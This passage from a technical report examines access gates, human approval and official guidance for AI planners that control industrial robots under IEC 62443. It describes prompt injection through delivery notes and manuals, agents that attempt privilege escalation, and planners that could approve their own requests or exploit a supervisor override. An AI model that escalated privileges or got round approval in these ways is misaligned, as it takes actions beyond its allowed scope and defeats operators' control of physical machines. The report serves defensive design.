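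Progent also can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The delivery note that changes the order of the boxes in the palletising cell is such an attack.

### Write actions through approved playbooks

Microsoft went further and took most of the consequential actions away from the agents. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that manages the networks of hundreds of data centres. The agents may read information about the core platform and network devices but may not change either. An agent that identifies a repair hands it to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. The playbook has the write permissions that the agent lacks.

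Every request must pass five levels of permission: general access to the platform, the particular tool, the function within it, the parameter values, and the current circumstances. The last level might require an active incident and limit the agent to ten devices. Each request also identifies the agent and the person who delegated the work. The agent receives only the access that both have, so a planner does not gain all of a shift leader's privileges, as it would by using the shift leader's account.

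Malik and colleagues report no unauthorized writes in eight months of operation with more than 20 agents and more than 60 playbooks. They also report blocking all 47 detected attempts by agents to gain higher privileges. They found that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because the language model hallucinated capabilities. Most refusals came from checks on parameter values. If planners in factories behave similarly, a robot controller that checks only function names would let through many commands it should refuse.

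There were no unauthorized writes largely because the system's design gave the agents no permission to write to the infrastructure. This does not show that every repair was a good idea, because if an agent misdiagnosed a fault and started an approved playbook on a healthy device, the change would still count as authorized. The figures come from the company that built the system, and the paper has no comparison period without the controls.

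The permission table for the palletising cell already resembles this design. place_box is in effect a playbook that a technician has written and tested, and the planner can only call it. The planner therefore can't write a bad robot program, but it can still choose a bad position, load or speed, so the gate has to check those choices.

### Costs to legitimate work

A gate that refuses every command would block every attack, so the number of legitimate commands it refuses matters as much as the number of attacks it blocks. Malik and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.3% for legitimate operations. At that rate, the gate on a palletising cell that handles 2,000 boxes a day would refuse about six legitimate commands, and someone would have to deal with each one or give the planner a safe way to retry.

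Excessive strictness can be a much bigger problem on a physical machine. In the excavator study, the gate that required an exact match stopped every attack but also refused 24 of the 120 legitimate cases because the tool tip had moved 4 mm since approval. In the loaded simulations, the joints had drifted slightly in all 52 delayed dispatches, so this gate would have refused every one. Heydari Shahna and colleagues solved this with a tolerance calculated from the machine's joint and cylinder limits. A gate for the palletising cell likewise needs a tolerance between the stated load and the scale reading, which the integrator has to derive from the scale's accuracy.

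Changes to a policy can also block work that used to succeed, for example when a widened permission uses up a quota too early. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy revisions to test a checker for this fault. The checker approved all 21 revisions that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers chose the revisions themselves, so the share that broke a workflow does not show how often such faults occur in practice. One approved revision raised how many times an agent could send a report. It preserved every workflow but also allowed a second report that the task did not call for, so an owner has to test a new permission table separately for blocked work and for new dangers.

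Some gates depend on people being available. Under Microsoft's design, the person who delegated the work must have an active session, which makes it hard for agents to deal with incidents at night. AuthGuard-R needs a new signature whenever a destination changes, so an operator has to be available if a room closes. The checks themselves add little delay. The excavator gateway typically took half a millisecond per case and Microsoft's averaged 3.2 milliseconds, whereas a robot movement takes several seconds.

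### How the gates compare with the standard

IEC 62443 requires only one of the six features in the table below, and three of the four designs lack it.

| Feature | AuthGuard-R | Excavator system | Progent | Playbook design | IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own identity for the AI software | Not part of the check | Not part of the check | Not part of the check | Yes, together with a person's identity | Required from SL 2, unique from SL 3 |
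| Limits on arguments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| Scope of a single task | Signed mission | Mission contract | Policy written from the user's request | Current incident or playbook | Permitted |
| Source of each value | Yes | Yes | No | Not described | Omitted |
| Expiry | Of the mission | Of the permission and each approval | Not described | Higher privileges last at most eight hours | Permitted |
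| Recheck during motion | No | Every 10 milliseconds | No | Not described | Permitted |

The two robot gates are designed for an untrustworthy planner and authenticate the operator's mission instead of the planner. This works in the experiments because the gate would refuse any command outside the mission, whoever sent it. To meet CR 1.2 at SL 2, an integrator would still have to give the planner an identity, such as a certificate for its connection to the gate. This is simple to add, but adding the other five features to a robot controller that already conforms would be much more work.

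The clearest omission in IEC 62443 is a check on the source of each value in a command. From SL 2, a component must be able to verify the origin of data it receives. A place_box call arrives as one message from the planner, so the planner is the verified origin of every value in it, even if the position came from a delivery note and the load from the scale. The two robot gates label these values separately. Without a check on the source of each value, the excavator gateway allowed 48 unauthorized dispatches.

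AuthGuard-R also logs more evidence for use after an accident than the six fields that CR 2.8 requires. Each record includes the mission, the action, the robot's state and the reason for the decision, and a cryptographic link to the previous record makes later changes detectable. Because an operator signed the mission, an investigator can establish who requested the work and which action the gate accepted.

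Microsoft's design is stricter on dual approval than RE (4) because an agent cannot start the approval process for a high-risk change. An owner could adopt the same rule for the palletising cell without buying new equipment, by not giving the planner's role the right to request such changes.

### Policies written by the experimenters

The robot experiments support the fairly narrow conclusion that the planner's mistakes do not become unauthorized movements if the policy is right, the gate receives accurate information and the planner has no other path to the machine. The studies mostly assume these conditions. Chepuri and Srivastava list the mission policy, the conversion of commands and the robot's position among their proofs' assumptions. If a delivery robot's positioning system reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, a correct gate can approve an action in the wrong room.

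The same people usually wrote both the policy and the attacks, so they knew what the policy had to cover. An integrator in a factory won't have that advantage. The excavator study reduces this problem a little by using a separate program to determine whether each dispatch was authorized, but that program also reflects the researchers' understanding of the task.

Even experts with this advantage make mistakes. Besides the missing battery condition in AuthGuard-R, Shivakumar and colleagues found a gap in their own example policy. The policy allowed an agent to send a report only after a program had removed the private fields, but it did not specify which document the program had to process. An agent could therefore run an attacker's text through the program and send the result in place of the report. Adding a rule closed the gap without blocking any of the six legitimate sequences of steps.

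Attack tests are unlikely to reveal such gaps if their designers take the policy as the definition of what is authorized. In the palletising cell, the first version of the permission table allows the planner to call place_box when there is no pallet. A tester who tries only commands the table forbids will never try this call, and the gate will get a perfect score. Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations also examine which unauthorized effects remain possible. For the owner, that means reviewing the accepted commands with someone who knows the process and asking what each could do at the worst moment.

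There is even less evidence from physical machines. The excavator results come from simulation, with a stationary base. Progent's agents worked on simulated office tasks. Microsoft's system is the only one of the four with a long record in production, and it controls networks, where an engineer can often restore the previous settings. A robot that crushes a box cannot undo the damage, so a rate of wrong decisions acceptable in a data centre may be too high for a robot.

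Both robot studies are only weeks old, and nobody appears to have replicated either. Heydari Shahna and colleagues cite AuthGuard-R but did not run it on their excavator. They have published their code, so another group could repeat the 552 attacks with mission contracts written by site managers who have not seen the attacks.

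## Human approval and official guidance

A gate enforces only its written policy, so an owner who doubts that the policy covers every case can have a person decide on certain commands. Two enhancements of CR 2.1 involve a person: supervisor override (RE 3), which applies from SL 3, and dual approval (RE 4), which applies at SL 4. The committees wrote both for control rooms staffed by people, and a planner changes how each works.

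### Who counts as an approver

Dual approval, covered in RE (4), is meant for serious changes but not for emergencies. RE (4) doesn't specify a type of user, so a supplier could let a program approve an action. By contrast, RE (2) explicitly covers human users, and the note to RE (3) mentions a supervisor and an operator.

ISA's non-repudiation requirement, CR 2.12, is compatible with this reading. It gives approving information as one example of an action that a component may have to attribute to a user. At SL 4, if a program gives one of the approvals, the component must therefore be able to prove which program it was.

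RE (4) also leaves open whether the user who requests an action counts as one of the two approvers. Counting the requester is often reasonable when the requester is a person. If an operator enters a new speed limit and a supervisor confirms it, two people have considered the change. But if a planner enters the limit, a product that counts the requester still requires only one confirmation, so only one person has considered the change.

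A planner's approval of its own request adds no confidence that the action is right, because the planner would not have made the request otherwise. The owner should therefore not count the request as an approval, and should require two people with separate accounts to approve the request. The planner must not be able to act in either person's session, because it could then approve its own request.

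CENELEC's draft amendment does not settle who may approve. To pass, a component only has to activate dual approval for the intended critical functions. But the draft applies this requirement, RE (4), to every authentication capability of the component, including those for software. A manufacturer would therefore struggle to justify requiring two approvals at the operator panel while accepting the same change over the network without any. The draft also recommends giving the evaluator a description of the approval mechanism. An owner could request this description before buying.

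An approval also has to apply to one exact command. In the excavator experiments, removing the link between an approval and the approved motion allowed 48 unauthorized dispatches. RE (4) does not mention such a link. The gate should show the approvers the complete command and discard their approvals if any value in it changes after they approve it.

### Supervisor override in a shared session

Because a supervisor override under RE (3) leaves the operator's session open, a planner working in that session gains the extra privileges too.

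Suppose a box jams at the end of the conveyor. The operator's role does not permit moving the arm to arbitrary coordinates, so the supervisor allows it for ten minutes. The planner, which runs in the operator's session, detects that the box has not arrived and sends the arm to fetch it, using coordinates estimated from a camera image. The robot controller would have rejected this command without the supervisor's permission, but now accepts it and records it under the operator's name. If the guard door is open, the safety controller stops the arm, but if the door is closed, the arm may hit the conveyor.

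A conformity test would not reveal that the override gives the planner extra privileges. The planner gets them because the session stays open, and CENELEC's criterion for RE (3) requires the override to work "without closing the current session".

To prevent this, an override should cover only the commands that one named person enters. No software process should act in a session while an override is active there. The planner therefore needs its own session and certificate. As an additional precaution, the gate can refuse and discard the planner's movement commands until the override ends, instead of saving them for later.

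If the owner lets the override last "until the pallet is complete", a planner that stops placing boxes would keep the override active indefinitely. A time limit avoids this because the planner cannot influence the clock.

### Requests in the palletising cell

Human approval is useful for only a few operations in the permission table. Some of the others happen too often for a person to check, and a planner should never be able to request the rest.

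| Operation | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Call place_box within its ranges | The gate | The calls are frequent and the gate can check the values |
| Use a new pallet pattern | One person | A drawing shows all 24 positions at once |
| Move to free coordinates to clear a jam | One person who can see the cell | The gate cannot judge whether the path is clear |
| Widen the range for load or speed | Two people | The change affects every later call |
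| Replace place_box | Two people, after a test run | The change alters what every later call does |
| Change mode, clear a protective stop, change safety settings or manage accounts | The planner cannot request these | An authorized person performs them directly |
| Stop the robot | Nobody | Waiting for approval could be dangerous |

An approval does not have to give the planner a new privilege. For example, once two people approve a new version of place_box, an engineer can load it while the planner's permission to upload programs stays at "refuse". The planner also shouldn't be able to ask someone to clear a protective stop, because a person in an office might approve the request without looking inside the cell.

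The number of approval requests depends mostly on what each approval covers. Assume the cell handles 2,000 boxes a day in two eight-hour shifts, each pallet holds 24 boxes and needs its own pattern, and one box in 200 causes an exception, such as a jam or a mismatch with the scale reading.

| What a person approves | Requests per shift | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every place_box call | 1,000 | 29 seconds |
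| Every pallet pattern | 42 | 11 minutes |
| Every exception | 5 | 96 minutes |

If every place_box call needed two approvals, people would have to make 2,000 decisions per shift. At ten seconds each, these would take about five and a half hours of working time, leaving little reason to use the robot. Approving patterns and exceptions instead produces 47 requests, which one operator could handle alongside other work.

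### How well people check requests

The best recent figures on how often people approve an AI agent's requests come from programming. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code on a user's computer, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

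A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. An experiment to measure how well people check commands has to include some they should refuse.

Anthropic ran such a test, and the website Hyrax reported the results. Testers saw 1,053 dangerous commands and blocked 143 (13.6%). A classifier, a program that sorts commands into acceptable and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

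This pattern fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Fewer requests should reduce fatigue but would not necessarily make people less trusting of a planner that is usually right.

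The test is limited evidence about factories. Anthropic used it to justify letting a classifier replace manual review in its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable. A programmer reading an unfamiliar command may also have less information than an operator who can see a crooked stack of boxes. But the operator may have several machines to watch, and the request may contain only a position, a load and a speed.

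If people in the palletising cell performed like the testers, a second approver would help less than the name "dual approval" suggests. Let p be the probability that one person blocks a dangerous request. If two people check independently and either can block it, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)².

Two people would block about 25% of dangerous requests at p = 0.136, and about 10% at p = 0.05, the rate for long sessions. The real figures could be lower, because someone who sees that a colleague has approved a request may check it less carefully.

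An automatic check makes a larger difference. If the classifier's 89% and one person's 13.6% were independent, together they would block about 90.5%, only 1.5 percentage points more than the classifier alone. For a robot, though, people and software tend to detect different errors. A gate can reliably compare two numbers a thousand times, while an experienced operator may notice that a pattern will collapse in the lorry.

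An operator who received a request every 29 seconds would reach the fiftieth after 24 minutes. With 47 requests per shift, the operator would stay just below fifty, the point at which the testers blocked only 5%. The threshold may be different in a factory, and a night's rest may not remove the habit of approving. The comparison is still a good reason not to request approval for every box.

What people review may matter as much as how often they review. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests, and concludes that they read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. That is plausible, but people may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they would detect dangerous plans. In the palletising cell, the closest equivalent to a plan is a pallet pattern, which an operator can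 judge meaningfully, unlike a single position number.

The gate should write each request from the values it has checked. If the planner wrote the request, it could describe a change inaccurately or make it sound more urgent than it is. The request should also show where each value came from, so that the operator can see, for example, that the positions came from a delivery note and not the order system. The owner can test the operators' attention by occasionally inserting a pattern they should refuse, as long as the gate would never execute it, even if an operator approved it.

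### What government agencies ask for

Government agencies have published two sets of joint advice that apply to a planner. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers operational technology, meaning computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. CISA wrote it with other American agencies and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with most of the same partners, covers AI agents in general and mainly discusses office and business IT. CISA describes its guidance as voluntary, and the Australian document is also written as general guidance.

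CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. It urges particular caution where AI directly influences control, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes control logic, owners should add points where people can intervene, based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the machine's state. CISA also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

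The palletising planner is an unusual application by this standard. CISA associates language models mainly with business networks and places predictive models closer to the machines. The planner actively controls a robot arm, and no person approves each movement. However, CISA's word is "limit", so the owner could argue that approved patterns, fixed ranges and an operator beside the cell limit the planner's control. That argument would be weaker if the planner wrote and replaced the robot's programs.

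CISA also prefers systems that send data out of the industrial network without giving the AI persistent access into it. This is easy if the planner runs on a PC inside the cell. If it runs in a supplier's data centre, its commands have to come in from outside. The gate could open an outgoing connection and collect one finished pallet pattern at a time, so nobody outside could open a connection to the cell. An operator could review each pattern before the gate used it.

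The Australian Signals Directorate is stricter about tasks, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive ones and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Stacking boxes behind a closed guard might qualify as low-risk, but changing the speed limit probably would not. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval and classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Otherwise, a planner in the palletising cell could avoid review by labelling its own requests "routine".

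The Australian guidance allows several agents to approve moderate-stakes actions, but requires human approval as well as agreement among the agents for high-stakes ones. It is clearer on this point than RE (4). But agreement among copies of one language model may mean very little, so an owner who uses agents as reviewers should at least give them independent information, such as the order data and the scale reading.

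The table compares the advice with the enhancements of CR 2.1 and, for identity, with CR 1.2.

| Subject | CISA | Australian Signals Directorate | IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write access | Limit active control without a human in the loop | Low-risk tasks, with the fewest privileges the task needs | RE (1): responsibilities and least privilege |
| Changing permissions | Operator should control when AI features are on or off | Agents may not change their own privileges | RE (2): an authorized role may change them |
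| Temporary privileges | No specific advice | Credentials issued when needed, which expire after the job | RE (3): override for a set time or sequence of events |
| Human decision | People take part in critical decisions | Human approval before high-impact actions | RE (4): two approvals, from unspecified users |
| Agent identity | Distinct from people and machines in logs | Own keys or certificates for each agent | CR 1.2: identity from SL 2, unique from SL 3 |

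The agencies' advice has no security levels, so an owner who follows the Australian guidance would give each planner its own certificate and require human approval for high-impact actions even in a cell with a target of SL 2, where IEC 62443 requires neither. But IEC 62443 is more specific about what a product must be able to do, which gives a manufacturer much more to build or test than advice to keep "a human in the loop". An owner can also demand a certificate of conformity from the manufacturer.

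RE (1) and the Australian guidance agree on least privilege but differ on timing. The guidance calls for verifying identity and authorization at runtime for every request, because a permission checked only at startup may be out of date when an agent uses it. It also calls for automatically restricting an agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour, whereas RE (3) allows permissions to be expanded. A gate that blocked the planner after five refused commands in a row would follow the guidance, and IEC 62443 would allow but not require it.

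The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on audit records conflicts with part of CENELEC's draft, which lets any authorized user disable security records. In one example from the guidance, an insider asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the insider had no authority to delete them. The guidance calls for a person to review every request to delete logs before the agent carries it out. It also recommends giving agents no write access to logs, which is simpler and safer for a planner.

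Both documents rely heavily on human review, though they recognise some of its weaknesses. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators, who may also rely too heavily on AI and lose the skill to run equipment by hand. It recommends training operators to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. To maintain their manual skills, operators of the palletising cell could run place_box from the panel for an hour each week. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly testing whether an agent can bypass human approval. Neither document limits how many requests a person should handle.

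The Australian Signals Directorate has since repeated its advice. In July 2026 it recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and in August it recommended having a person review, approve and monitor what agents do. Anthropic took the opposite approach for routine commands that same month, when it moved to automatic review. The two positions are compatible if people review only a few important actions, which is mostly what the agencies ask for.

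### Whether IEC 62443 is enough

Some practitioners think IEC 62443 already deals with AI. Labs's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* quotes Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, as saying that anyone who follows the standard should have "little risk from embedded AI". He bases this on zones and conduits, the series' model for dividing a network into groups of assets and controlling the connections between them. The network blocks an AI component from communicating outside its zone unless the owner has allowed it.

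Dividing a factory's network into zones is a strong defence against many of the dangers that Labs discusses, such as an AI feature that sends production data to its supplier, and against a planner that tries to reach other machines. In a well-divided factory, a faulty palletising planner could not change the paint line's settings whatever its model produced, so nobody would have to predict the planner's behaviour for the restriction to work.

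But zones and conduits belong to restricted data flow (FR 5), and the owner has deliberately allowed the planner's connection to the gate. A place_box call for a missing pallet uses this connection correctly, as does a call whose position came from a misleading delivery note seen by a camera. Reynolds was speaking about embedded AI in general, and his argument is much weaker for software whose job is to command a machine. Following the whole series does include a risk assessment, which ought to identify such commands, but the assessment would then have to produce rules that CR 2.1 does not require.

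Two representatives of Rockwell Automation partly agree with Reynolds. Lee Coffey told Labs that AI does not fundamentally change how cybersecurity should be managed. Lauren Blocker recommended familiar measures such as least privilege and disabling inactive accounts. She also recommended watching for unexpected changes to configurations and process variables, even when they come through authenticated accounts. Such monitoring is useful for a planner because its mistakes always come through an authenticated account, but monitoring may detect a wrong load only after the arm has moved.

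An IBM survey that Labs describes offers only weak support for either side. In the survey, 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Blocker considers this a familiar problem with connected systems, while Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty wants specific identity and access controls for AI models and services. However, the survey concerned business systems, and the 97% would be informative only if compared with the share of organisations without breaches that also lacked such controls.

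Other practitioners want more than the standard requires. Mike Carr of Xona Systems, which sells secure remote access, told Labs that AI tools should have no direct access to production equipment. He also wants a person to approve any change that AI recommends for critical infrastructure. Zentera's *How to Secure AI Agent Access to Operational Technology* calls for a distinct identity for each agent, inspection of its sessions at a controlled point, and a tested way to disconnect it within seconds. Zentera considers an agent that summarises maintenance logs a reasonable first deployment, but not one that writes set points.

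Zentera sells products that provide these controls, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the need for them. Its proposal is still close to Reynolds's position, because it presents the controls as an application of zones and conduits. In its example, an agent at a chemical plant reads an equipment manual that contains a malicious instruction to retrieve files from engineering computers. The attempt fails, as Reynolds would expect, because the agent's zone has no network route to those computers.

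The disagreement is therefore mainly about permitted connections. Zentera would inspect the prompts, responses and tool calls that pass through them, whereas Reynolds's argument covers only the boundary. Inspection would not detect that the pallet is missing unless the inspecting software also had the sensor reading. The agencies take a position between the two. The Australian Signals Directorate wants owners to manage AI within their existing security frameworks but warns that controls designed for people do not always work for agents. CISA adds that current AI standards mostly address office IT, so an owner who finds IEC 62443 insufficient for a planner cannot yet simply replace it with an AI standard.
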